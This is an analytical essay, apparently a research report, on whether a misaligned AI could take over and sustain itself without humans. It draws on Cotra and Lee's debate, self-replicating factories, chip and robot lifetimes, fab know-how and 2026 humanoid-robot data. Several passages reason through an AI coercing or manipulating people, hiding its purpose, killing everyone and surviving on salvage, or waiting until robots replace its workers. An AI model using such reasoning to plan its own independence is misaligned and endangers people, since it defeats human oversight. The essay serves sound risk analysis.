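AI direction might also reduce the skill each job needs. At the Manhattan Project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women with little scientific training operated the machines that separated uranium, watching dials and adjusting knobs as instructed. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan District, recalled that they outproduced a team of scientists in a trial because the scientists kept stopping to investigate small changes. If an AI could simplify skilled jobs this much, it could replace a striking specialist with almost anyone willing to do the work. But experts had designed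 the Oak Ridge machines, and other experts repaired them. An AI would have to supply that expertise itself, including the tacit knowledge.

### Ruling through people who still do the work

Cotra thinks it's plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. They might also manipulate or coerce some people into building what they need to become self-sufficient, perhaps in secret.

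If she is right, the Need premise is weaker too, because an AI that ruled through people could leave most of the driving, mining and policing to them while it waited years for its own robots. A shortage of magnets or screws would slow its replacement of the workers without weakening its control over them.

In his conversation with Cotra in Asterisk, Lee agreed that an AI could in theory make all of a society's decisions while people with cameras and earpieces carried them out, and that this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. But he doubted that people would put up with it, and hoped they wouldn't. He also pointed out that the work is spread all over the world. If an industry needs a metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. A volunteer in Ohio could learn through an earpiece how to fix the mine's conveyor belt, but would still have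 to travel there to do it.

British rule in India is a useful test case, because a small group controlled a large and scattered population that did nearly all the work. Around 1900 the Indian Civil Service had about 1,000 members, most of them British, for almost 300 million people. Below them were hundreds of thousands of Indian clerks, policemen and soldiers. Mohandas Gandhi concluded in 1909 that the English had not taken India but that Indians had given it to them.

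Indians found it hard to withdraw the help that British rule depended on. When most of the Indian soldiers in the Bengal Army rebelled in 1857, Britain came close to losing northern India. It recovered with reinforcements from abroad and with Indian troops, many of them from Punjab, who stayed loyal or had grievances against the rebels. India did not become independent for another ninety years. Divided loyalties helped the British at least as much as they hindered them, because they made a united refusal so hard to arrange. Defenders of the chokepoint argument often cite such divisions as an obstacle to an AI that needs people's help.

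Unlike Britain, a misaligned AI would begin without an army or a home country that rebels could not reach. But it could perhaps speak privately to every person in their own language, which a thousand officials could not do.

Indian clerks could also expect the government to go on needing clerks. People who worked for an AI would have less security, because the AI would need them only until robots could do their jobs. If they understood this, they would have good reason to stop before they finished building the robots. But each machinist might reason that the robots would arrive whether or not he made the gears, so he might as well take the wages.

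## Self-sufficiency: running and replacing machines without people

Unlike a self-sufficient AI, one that ruled through human workers would have to keep them willing or afraid for as long as it needed them. Cotra counts the chips, the robots and the industry that powers and produces them as part of the AI population. All of it has to keep running and multiplying without people, so a program that runs on hardware only people can repair is not self-sufficient, however brilliant it is.

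Passing the test takes three kinds of work. The AI has to keep its electricity and cooling running from day to day. Over the years, it has to repair its machines and replace the ones that wear out. It also has to grow, which eventually means mining quartz, making chips from it and building power stations to run them. Cotra points out that growth could begin without new hardware, because more efficient software would let more copies run on the same chips, but these gains would run out.

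An AI that could do only some of this work might still outlive us. Suppose it could keep its machines powered and repaired for 20 years but couldn't build a chip. It wouldn't be self-sufficient on the day people died, but it might become so 15 years later. Whether an AI could kill everyone and survive therefore depends on whether it could learn the missing skills before its machines wore out.

Even an AI with the skills to run a power station through robots might have no robots there if people were still running the station when they died. Cotra doubts that this gap between what AI can do and what it is used for would last more than a couple of years in the AI industry, where companies already automate as much of their own work as they can. Such a short gap seems less likely for mines and electricity grids, which have other owners and more regulators, although Cotra suggests that AI companies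 could take over slow suppliers' work themselves. Cotra also expects a period in which nobody is sure how replaceable the last few human workers are, and the AI might be unsure too.

### Machines that build copies of themselves

The theory of self-replicating machines began with the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to know how a machine would have to be organised to reproduce. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe his "kinematic machine", which is surrounded by spare parts and carries a tape of instructions. The machine picks up parts one at a time, throwing back the wrong ones until it finds the one the tape specifies. It finds the next part in the same way and joins the two. Once it has built a duplicate of itself, it copies the tape into the duplicate and switches it on.

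Von Neumann described a self-replicating machine with four properties. It can carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can. It can handle the kinds of material, energy and information it is made of. It can build any machine that can be assembled from a given set of parts, and it is itself made of parts from that set. His proof that one machine can have all four properties covers only a more abstract model, a grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules.

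The proof shows that self-copying machines are logically possible. It does not address where the parts come from, because it assumes a sea of parts that never runs out. A robot on Earth would have to get its parts from a supply chain.

In 1980 a NASA summer study tried to design a machine that would make its own parts. NASA published the results in *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), which proposes an automatic factory on the Moon. The section *Feasibility* makes the engineering case for a factory that would start as a 100-tonne "seed". Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate it into elements, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells. The seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy of itself.

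Closure is the share of its own parts and materials that such a system can make. The NASA team required closure in matter, energy and information, so a factory that made all its own parts but needed instructions from Earth would not meet the requirement. They also asked whether the factory could make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A factory that needs twelve bearings a day but can make only ten would fail on quantity, even though it can make that kind of part.

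Filling a gap can create new ones, because the machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. *Feasibility* gives a formula for how far the list grows. If making each kind of part requires an average of r new kinds, and r is less than one, a list that starts with N kinds of part ends with N/(1 − r). If r is more than one, the list never stops growing. A design with 1,000 kinds of part would end with 2,000 if r were 0.5, and with 10,000 if r were 0.9. Using the same few motors, screws and bearings everywhere keeps r low.

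The world economy already has full closure, since people and machines together make every machine it uses. The NASA team did not know how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be. An AI that wanted to replace the present economy with a much smaller one would have to find out.

### What NASA's closure figures measure

*Feasibility* gives a closure figure of 90 to 96 per cent from earlier work on manufacturing in space. The figure applies to "specific nonreplicating production applications", meaning factories that make some product but do not copy themselves, and not to the lunar factory. The other 4 to 10 per cent would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

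The team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil each possible factory design would have to process to obtain one kilogram of the right mixture of chemical elements, assuming that it recovered 93 per cent of each element. A factory made from the 84 elements that American industry uses would need 2,984 kilograms of soil for full closure. An average mix of 28 elements would need 1,631 kilograms, and the team's simplified factory, with only 18 elements, would need 45. All three designs could get more than 90 per cent of their material from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil, so nearly all the soil would be processed to obtain the last few per cent.

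A designer who sticks to common elements can therefore reach full closure in materials with a reasonable amount of soil. By the team's figures, a new 100-tonne copy of the simplified factory would take about 4,500 tonnes. But having plenty of silicon, one of the most common elements on the Moon and on Earth, does not enable anyone to make a chip. The team presented the seed as a proof of principle and called its component figures crude estimates.

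One proposal would build up to a full self-replicating factory through four stages on Earth. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would then make another copy to show that it could also replicate. In the second, the robot would assemble other useful products as well. It would get only metal bars, sheets and ingots in the third stage, and only ores and soil in the fourth. Today's robot industry has not completed even the first stage, because final assembly of humanoids still depends on people.

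### Light parts and missing chips

If a system of machines has closure c, measured by mass, then a fraction 1 − c of every new machine has to come from outside. Each tonne of imports therefore supports 1/(1 − c) tonnes of new machines. At 90 per cent closure that is 10 tonnes, at 96 per cent it is 25, and at 99 per cent it is 100. Going from 96 to 99 per cent cuts the imports needed for a given mass of new machines by three-quarters.

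Closure by mass is a useful measure for planning a moon base, where every imported kilogram has to go up on a rocket, but it is misleading for a robot industry that lacks chips. Suppose a 60-kilogram robot contains 60 grams of chips. An industry that can make everything except the chips has 99.9 per cent closure by mass, but without them it can't build a single working robot, as the fixed-proportions model correctly predicts.

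Low mass also helps the AI, because light parts are easy to store. One tonne of those chips would equip more than 16,000 robots, and a few lorry-loads would equip a million. An AI that had filled a warehouse in advance could keep building robots for years without a chip plant. Steel is much harder to stockpile on that scale, though it is also much easier to make than chips.

A stockpile of chips limits how many robots an AI can build, and a fast-growing fleet reaches that limit quickly. If an AI starts with 1,000 robots and has enough chips for a million, its fleet can double about ten times before the chips run out. Twice as many chips would allow only one more doubling. To keep expanding the fleet after that, the AI would need its own chip plant.

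### How long the existing machines would last

An AI could also live off the chips and machines that people leave behind. A simple model gives a rough idea of how long that would work. The AI starts with S₀ working chips and needs at least M of them. Each chip has the same chance of failing in any given year, whatever its age, and lasts L years on average. After t years the number still working is

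S(t) = S₀ e^(−t/L),

which falls to the minimum after

T = L × ln(S₀/M) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Heninger's figure for the life of a graphics processor, in his post for AI Impacts, was about five to seven years. With L at six years and a hundred times as many chips as the AI needs, T is 6 × 4.6, or about 28 years.

A longer average life helps much more than extra stock, because the time the stock lasts grows only with its logarithm. Doubling the hundredfold surplus to two hundred times the minimum would add only about four years. With an average life of 20 years, the hundredfold surplus would last 92 years. Owners often replace graphics processors because better ones have come out, so the age at which processors are retired is a poor guide to how long they could run with careful use.

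The assumption of a constant failure rate also matters a lot. If chips all wore out at about the same age, an AI that kept a hundredfold surplus running would lose all of it after about six years. If chips also didn't age in storage, the AI could use up one batch at a time and make the same surplus last 600 years. Real electronics do age in storage, but usually more slowly than in use. An AI with few chips and a long plan would therefore switch most of them off and think more slowly as a result.

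The AI would need many things besides chips. The system fails when the first essential part falls below its minimum, so the lowest T sets the limit. All the figures in this table except the chip life are illustrative.

| Part | Average life | Stock compared with the minimum | Time until too few are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 6 years | 100 times | 28 years |
| Inverters for solar power | 12 years | 5 times | 19 years |
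| Robot hands | 1 year | 10 times | 2.3 years |
| Pump seals for cooling | 6 months | 2 times | 4 months |

An AI with these stocks would have four months, not 28 years, unless it could make seals or do without pumps. Seals are simple, so it might well learn to make them in time. The limit would then be the robots' hands, at a little over two years, and good robotic hands are hard to build. Short-lived parts threaten the AI most when they are also hard to make, and hands are the clearest example.

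Robots would also have to repair one another. In his conversation with Cotra in Asterisk, Lee gave the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has stopped working. He contrasted this with the human body, which works for decades and heals its own cuts. If a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes other robots 20 hours, the fleet spends a fifth of its working time on repairs. If each repair takes 100 hours, the fleet has no time for anything else.

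### Rebuilding from salvage

Steven Byrnes made his case for rebuilding from existing machines in a discussion on LessWrong. He imagines that everyone dies at once and one AI survives, as clever as von Neumann, with a single chip, a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. Each additional chip and panel the robots salvage runs another AI of the same ability, and each robot they build from scavenged parts adds labour. Byrnes thinks they would find usable chips in every house on the street and hundreds of millions more in data centres. Solar cells can last for 30 years, and he says that graphics processors reportedly last for decades, particularly if kept cool and free of dust.

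Byrnes was answering a commenter who said that such robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months if modern industry disappeared. The commenter thought an AI in this position would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots, because it would have little computing power and the easily reached resources would be gone. When Byrnes asked what exactly would break that soon, the commenter said that generators would fail, leaving the AI with electricity for two weeks at most. The commenter cited two Reddit discussions as evidence.

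Byrnes replied that he had put solar panels in the story so that the AI would not need a grid. The commenter had missed this and had been discussing an AI that did need one. The commenter agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

The commenter is probably right about an AI that depends on the grid. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. Coal-fired stations usually hold a few weeks of fuel, and gas-fired ones depend on pipelines that people run. After a storm, nobody would repair the power lines. Some dams and solar farms might keep working, but robots would have to connect them to the data centres.

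Solar power would take more equipment than Byrnes's story suggests. A 400-watt panel produces perhaps 70 watts on average over day and night, whereas Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can draw 700. Each chip would need about ten panels, plus a battery to run at night. By the end of 2024, the world had more than two terawatts of solar capacity, equivalent to five billion panels of this size, or enough for about 500 million chips. Collecting and wiring the panels with two robots would be harder than finding them.

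A more serious uncertainty is how much computing the AI needs. Byrnes assumes that future AI will be efficient enough to run at a human level on one chip, but the commenter expects the first very powerful systems to need far more. If one copy needed 1,000 chips working together, the survivors would have to maintain 10,000 panels and a room full of fast connections from the first day, instead of starting small and adding one chip at a time.

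Byrnes may also expect too much of simple robots. He points out that students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control. This is good evidence that a clever operator can do a lot with a crude body. But another LessWrong writer, who had worked on data-centre reliability at Google, reported that it is very hard to get a robot to re-seat optical cables reliably. As a warning sign, the writer proposed a sealed data centre whose machines repair everything inside it and take in only discarded electronics.

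For the long run, Byrnes proposes a much simpler chip industry based on electron-beam lithography, which draws a chip's pattern with a beam of electrons. He says it has finer resolution than EUV and is far easier to build, but is too slow for any company to use for mass production. An AI that didn't care about cost could fill square kilometres of warehouse with millions of the machines. If each took ten days to pattern a single layer on one wafer (an assumed figure), 48,000 of them would match an EUV machine that patterns 200 wafers an hour. This would get around ASML, the strongest chokepoint in the supply chain, but the AI would still need the rest of a chip plant to grow crystals, deposit thin films, etch them and keep everything extremely clean.

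The salvage argument makes it plausible that an AI could survive everyone's death if it is efficient and has some robots in the right places. But waiting until robots ran the mines and power stations would avoid most of the danger, so relying on salvage would not be a sensible plan. The dependence Heninger described is therefore a better reason to expect an AI to wait than to think it could never survive alone.

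### Know-how without the workers

Lee asked what would happen if every employee in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan each have very specific knowledge, much of it tacit, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

A plant that lacks such knowledge can still turn out wafers, but fewer of the chips on them work. The share that works is the yield. In the simplest model of it, fatal defects fall on the wafer at random, and

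Y = e^(−A × D),

where A is the area of one chip in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A large AI chip has an area of about 8 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 45 per cent of such chips work. With 0.5 defects, fewer than 2 per cent do. A chip of 1 square centimetre would still have a yield of 61 per cent at that higher defect rate.

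Inexperience would therefore lower yields far more for large chips than for small ones. An AI with a badly run plant could make many small chips and link them together, though this would be slower and use more electricity. Press reports have often put Samsung's yields well below TSMC's on the newest processes, but gaps between companies are hard to measure because foundries treat their yields as trade secrets.

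TSMC's first plant in Arizona is a partial test of whether know-how can be moved. In 2023 the company postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and brought in experienced staff from Taiwan. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, the head of its American business, said that early yields in Arizona were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan, according to Bloomberg. TSMC transferred the know-how within a few years, but it did so by sending people who already had it.

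When the American government needed more Fogbank, a secret material used in its nuclear warheads, in the 2000s, few records of the old process existed and most of the staff had retired or left. The new material did not work properly until scientists found that the final product needed an impurity from the original ingredients, which modern purification had removed. The first makers had never known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records of what they knew would not have helped. Relearning the process delayed the warhead programme by about a year and cost almost $70 million.

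Fogbank supports both sides of the argument between Lee and Cotra. It shows that documents can leave out something essential, but also that people who had never made the material could work it out by experiment. Cotra replied to Lee's example that companies would already have trained AI systems on the tacit knowledge by rewarding them for doing the chip workers' tasks well, because automating those tasks is profitable. Cotra also argued that AI might become so good at learning new things that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

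The profit motive to automate is strong at TSMC, where demand for AI chips exceeds what the plants can make. The interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that it is weaker for the thousands of minor suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expected general-purpose robots to cover those suppliers' jobs too, just as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time from very broad training. Lee also doubted that there was much to gain from further automation inside the plants. He assumed that most routine tasks there were already automated and that people stayed on to fix the machines when they failed. Those repairs are the tasks for which an AI would have the fewest examples to learn from.

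Fast thinking can't eliminate the time that trial and error takes. A wafer spends roughly three months in a leading-edge plant, so if each experiment builds on the last and its result appears only in the finished chip, the AI could run about four a year. Twenty rounds would take five years. The AI could speed this up by testing many variations in each round and measuring wafers halfway through. Five years is well within the 28 years that its chips might last, but longer than the two years that its robots' hands would last.

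The same stock formula shows how large a surplus an AI would need to survive a longer period of learning. If chips fail at a constant rate and last six years on average, surviving 50 years would require more than 4,000 times the minimum stock, compared with 12 times if they last 20 years. Whether an AI could survive Lee's "decades" therefore depends on how long its hardware lasts.

### Difficulty ratings from language models

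Yamakawa (2024) tries to assess the whole problem, technology by technology, in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*. He lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to survive physically, in five groups: maintaining and replicating hardware, managing resources, sensing, learning, and communicating. He rates the difficulty of each from 1 (solvable within a few months to several years) to 5 (may take more than a century). He considers four situations: people help on the spot, people help remotely, AI systems work alone on Earth, or AI systems work alone in space.

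Yamakawa concludes that an AI without human help would probably need more than 100 years to become self-sufficient with current technology, and that human help could shorten this considerably. Self-replication and obtaining raw materials were among the most difficult parts.

Yamakawa drew up the list of technologies with ChatGPT's help, then asked versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to rate each one. In four of the five runs, the models rated the task as harder the less people were involved. One of the two Gemini runs gave the opposite order, with the task easiest for an AI alone in space. Yamakawa offers reasons why this might be right, such as plentiful sunlight, but ratings that can reverse from one run to the next are weak evidence. The four runs with the same order also differed on how long the technologies would take on Earth without people. Two gave estimates of a century or more for many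 of them, while the other two gave estimates of several decades to a century for most.

He warns that such predictions are not very credible. The models that gave them were also from an early generation, and one had no training data from after September 2021. The ratings may reflect what people had written on the subject by then more than how hard the work is. Some of the hardest items on the list concern ethical judgement, including whether an AI can follow human social norms, and an AI that had killed everyone could survive without such judgement. The list is still useful because it includes jobs that are easy to forget, such as keeping spare parts in the right place and protecting hardware from animals and the weather.

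### How many people today's AI needs

Counting the people AI systems still depend on would show how far AI is from self-sufficiency, without requiring predictions about its future skills. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to keep the current AI population running. Lee agreed, but neither had a study to cite. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain of production, task by task, and track how many people could die without affecting the AI systems.

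An estimate of how many people AI relies on would depend on the counting method. A copper mine with 1,000 workers might sell 1 per cent of its metal to the AI industry. In proportion to sales, AI relies on ten of those workers. But if the mine needed 300 to operate at all, AI would rely on 300. Counting by sales would make AI look much closer to self-sufficiency than it is. The estimate also depends on the period, since keeping existing data centres powered for a month takes far fewer people than replacing their chips over ten years.

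Cotra and Lee disagreed about how few people an AI civilisation would need to work alongside its robots. Cotra thought it plausible that millions of robots could run one with only thousands of humans doing the odd jobs that robots could not. Lee thought that even a society in which an AI directed every worker would need tens of millions of people, because the jobs that robots can't finish are so widely scattered. He conceded that people could redesign machines to suit clumsy robots, for instance with bigger knobs.

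An AI that needs a thousand people to sustain it would find a takeover much easier than one that needs a million. Cotra argued that once an AI needed only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or defectors could be enough.

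## How fast robots could take over the remaining human work

The Duration premise depends on how quickly the number of people an AI needs falls from tens of millions to a few thousand, and then to none. Chokepoints could protect people for two generations if that takes fifty years, but if it takes ten, a hostile AI might only have to wait until it no longer needs people.

### Humanoid robots in late 2026

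Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly 300 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). They shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times the 2025 total.

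Counts of humanoid robots vary because firms disagree about what a humanoid is. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted roughly 13,000 (Ngo, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, 2026), while IDC counted about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) found only about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional service use (The Business Times, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). The IFR includes robots on wheels if they look human and work autonomously in places designed for people. Unitree complains that its rival AgiBot inflates its own total by counting wheeled machines (El Diario Web, *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año*, 2026).

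Few of these robots are used in manufacturing. According to Counterpoint, 33.6 per cent of those in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, 27 per cent into research and producing training data, and 19 per cent into guiding visitors. Manufacturing took 12.8 per cent, or about 2,800 robots, and logistics took 4.9 per cent. By comparison, factories installed more than 600,000 conventional industrial robots in all of 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

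This seems to contradict a figure from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, quoted in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 per cent of shipments in the same six months. But Counterpoint's shares for entertainment, guiding, manufacturing and logistics also add up to 70 per cent, so the two firms may differ only in whether they count entertainment as a commercial use.

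AgiBot gives a more optimistic account of its progress in factories. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports the company's claim that its robots separate good products from faulty ones with a 100 per cent success rate. The first workstation took about four months to get running, and each copy took one to two weeks. If that is typical, moving a humanoid into a new job has become much faster. Independent observers are more cautious. The IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work, and that carmakers were running pilots with single- or double-digit numbers of robots in their plants. In December 2026 Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse use as proof of concept.

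AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. Counterpoint's figures imply that it shipped about 14,300 in the first nine months. To reach 40,000, it would have had to ship more than 25,000 in the last quarter, which is more than all the world's makers shipped in the first half of the year.

Robot prices have fallen faster than the parts costs in the previous sections might suggest. IDC's total of $440 million in revenue for 18,000 robots works out at about $24,000 each. Small robots lower this average. Full-size humanoids brought in 41.6 per cent of the revenue, and if they made up a quarter of all units, as they did at AgiBot, they sold for about $41,000 each.

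Reliability is harder to establish, because makers advertise their successes and rarely publish breakdown rates. Figure AI reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded over 90,000 metal parts. A full-time worker works that many hours in about eight months. The company also said the forearm had failed more often than any other part. These are the company's own figures, and the total running time does not show how often someone had to step in.

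Robot hands are still crude. Toyota's ELEY, a wheeled robot with two-fingered grippers, practised folding a T-shirt 1,500 times over two weeks before it could do it almost without error, according to Ekonomim's *Dünya devinin fabrikalarında 400 bin robot insanlarla birlikte çalışacak*. A person would need only a handful of attempts, but Toyota could copy ELEY's skill to every similar robot, whereas each new human employee has to learn it from scratch.

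### How many people automated factories still employ

The most automated factories have needed few people for decades. The Japanese company Fanuc has run a plant since 2001 in which robots build other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days without supervision. The New York Times reported in 2012 that 128 robot arms made electric shavers at a Philips factory in the Netherlands. The Philips factory still had several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many as a sister plant in China. The Fanuc and Philips factories both make a narrow range of products from parts that other companies deliver.

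Chip plants are also highly automated, but they employ many more people. When the US government announced subsidies in 2024 for TSMC's three planned plants in Arizona, it expected the plants to create about 6,000 direct jobs, or roughly 2,000 each. That figure excludes employees of the firms that supply chemicals and service the equipment.

Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026) describes a new UBTech plant as the world's first in which humanoids assemble humanoids. If the robots there do the whole job, including the cables, UBTech has completed the first stage of the old proposal for a self-replicating factory, in which a robot builds a copy of itself from finished parts. The plant is only a more automated version of an ordinary factory if people still do the difficult tenth of the work. A count of the people working there would be better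 evidence of which is true than a video.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee told Asterisk that his median estimate was fifty years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate physical work and software at the same time, as they are already trying to do, and that AI will become much more intelligent overall. It also allows for the possibility that a very intelligent AI could invent something that makes today's kind of robot unnecessary. Even if humanoid robots are thirty years away, that would therefore undermine only part of her case.

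Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. As a reporter six years earlier, he had visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still haven't done so. Lee could not name a missing breakthrough, and suspected that the causes were a mixture of unreliable machines, human labour for repairs and low profits. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but the company still needs years to build enough cars and obtain permits.

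Cotra and Lee disagreed most directly about why the humanoid robots already on sale are not very useful. Cotra leaned towards blaming their software, and she thinks software was also the main obstacle for self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make tens of thousands of existing robots useful almost at once. Lee would not be surprised if AI became clever enough within ten years, but he thinks the robots' bodies would still be too clumsy and fragile, and their battery life too short.

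Remote control partly tests whether a robot's body or its software is the limit. If a skilled person can do a job by operating a robot, the body is good enough and the software is the limit. Byrnes's example of remotely operated robots that can cook a meal despite having no fingers supports Cotra's view. The difficulty of getting a robot to re-seat optical cables supports Lee's, and handling cables is more relevant than cooking to running a data centre.

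### Rodney Brooks on touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that made the Roomba, made the best-known case against today's robot hands in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Several companies hope humanoids will learn manual skills from videos of people at work, but Brooks objects that video does not record what the fingers feel. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people rely on them constantly without noticing. He cites an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a person lit a match, then tried again with numbed fingertips. The second attempt took about four times as long, even though the person's eyes and muscles worked as before.

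Brooks argues that AI learned to recognise speech and images from data that engineers already knew how to capture, but that nobody has a comparable way of recording touch. Collier, interviewing Cotra and Lee, summarised him as saying that the sensors needed to collect the training data do not really exist yet.

She also reported the common reply that a robot hand could combine a pressure sensor with infrared or some other sense that people lack. The reply compares this to self-driving cars, which use radar and lidar (laser distance measurement) to make up for what a human eye can do and a camera cannot. But a driver mainly needs to know where things are, which lidar measures directly. No sensor that works at a distance measures whether a screw's thread has caught, which a person starting the screw needs to know.

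A better reply is that most work doesn't need a human hand, particularly if people redesign machines to suit clumsy robots, as Lee accepted they could. Johansson's volunteer did eventually light the match, and an AI that pays no wages might accept robots that take four times as long. But breakage is a bigger problem than slowness, because a robot that can't feel how hard it is pushing may snap a connector however long it takes.

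Brooks also warns that walking humanoids can injure people when they fall, which is a good reason to expect slow adoption in homes and shops. This risk would not slow an AI that used them in a factory with no people in it.

### Repairs, reliability and profit

Cotra asked Lee whether it wouldn't be right to extrapolate, as forecasters do with solar panels, if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs tend to fall predictably once production starts to grow, but he didn't think reliability improved as predictably. He said that Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of situations correctly about ten years ago, and that predicting when it would reach 99.99 per cent turned out to be very hard.

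The gap between 99 and 99.99 per cent reliability is larger than it looks. If a job has 100 steps and a robot gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the job without an error only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.99 per cent per step, it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. A robot could give an impressive demonstration at either rate, but if it performed 1,000 operations a day, it would need help ten times a day at 99 per cent and once every ten days at 99.99 per cent.

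Repair costs also affect who buys robots. Lee said that for most tasks, a simpler machine can already do 90 per cent of the work more cheaply, as long as a person puts the box of parts next to it. A company would gain little by replacing that person with a humanoid that breaks down every week. The incentive is stronger in chipmaking, where a shortage of trained staff can delay a new plant.

Lee's argument about profit is good evidence about what companies will do but weaker evidence about what an AI could do. An AI that wanted independence and controlled a large budget might pay for automation that loses money, but it would have to hide the purpose or get the owners to approve the loss.

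### A factory that builds factories

The IFR counted five million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before. At that rate the number doubles in about eight years. In their research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the doubling time would start at about one year once AI and robots could do all the physical work. They reach that figure in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and unlimited cheap AI to control it.

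The first method treats industry as a machine for making more industry. If a factory worth $1 billion turns out $1 billion of new equipment a year, it can reproduce itself in a year. In general,

T = K / V,

where T is the doubling time in years, K is the value of the physical capital and V is the value it adds each year. (The note's summary table prints the fraction upside down, though its worked examples use it correctly.) Using data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis for 2022, Davidson and Hadshar put V at $2.6 billion and K at $5.4 billion for American manufacturing. They must mean trillions. The US economy produced about $26 trillion that year according to the Bureau, and manufacturing accounts for roughly a tenth of it. The slip makes no difference to the result, because only the ratio matters: 5.4 / 2.6 is about 2.1 years.

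They then adjust this figure. They treat construction time as a small effect because, although complex factories often take more than a year to build, determined builders have been faster. The calculation also ignores human labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, but they expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh this omission. Superhuman management might also shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

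The most serious objection is that manufacturing cannot reproduce itself alone. It buys ore, electricity and transport from industries that have their own capital, and power stations and railways are expensive compared with what they earn in a year. If the factories need another $5 trillion of such capital, which adds $1 trillion of value a year, the ratio becomes 10.4 / 3.6, or 2.9 years. The added figures are illustrative, but including these suppliers would almost certainly lengthen the estimate.

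Machines also wear out while they are making new ones. If industry adds 48 per cent to its capital each year and reinvests continuously, its capital doubles in about 1.4 years, or 1.8 years if 10 per cent of it wears out annually. Much of American manufacturing also makes food, medicines and fuel, and a dairy cannot switch to making machine tools just because its output has the same price.

Working at night would probably add little output in the most important industries, because chip plants, steelworks and refineries already run around the clock. The new industry also could not grow faster than its power supply. Today's solar panels take roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them, so an industry powered entirely by its own new panels would struggle to double much faster than once a year.

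### A robot that pays for itself

The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the price of another one. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and AI direction might make it twice as productive per hour as the average person, so its work would be worth 6 × $40,000, or $240,000 a year. If a robot costs $100,000, its work would cover the price of another in 100 / 240 of a year, or five months.

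Davidson and Hadshar consider this too simple. The $100,000 covers only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over many years of production. If the number of robots doubled quickly, the number of factories would have to double at the same rate, and each factory would have to pay for itself within one doubling. If owners now spread the cost over ten years, a one-year doubling time would make the factory's share of each robot's price ten times as high, and a two-year doubling time five times as high.

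The extreme case, in which the whole price is factory cost, has a simple solution. Let P be the price of a robot, W the value of its work per year and A the number of years over which owners now spread the cost. The robot has to earn P × A / T within a time T, so W × T = P × A / T, and

T = √(A × P / W).

With A at 10 years, P at $100,000 and W at $240,000, T is about two years, or about a year and a half if factories account for only half the price. Both results fall within the range of one to two years that Davidson and Hadshar reach by rougher reasoning. They note that building factories now takes one to two years, and that a five-month doubling time would require builders to finish in weeks. They then halve their estimate, bringing it back to about a year or less, on the assumption that human office work makes up half the cost of a robot and AI would do it almost for free.

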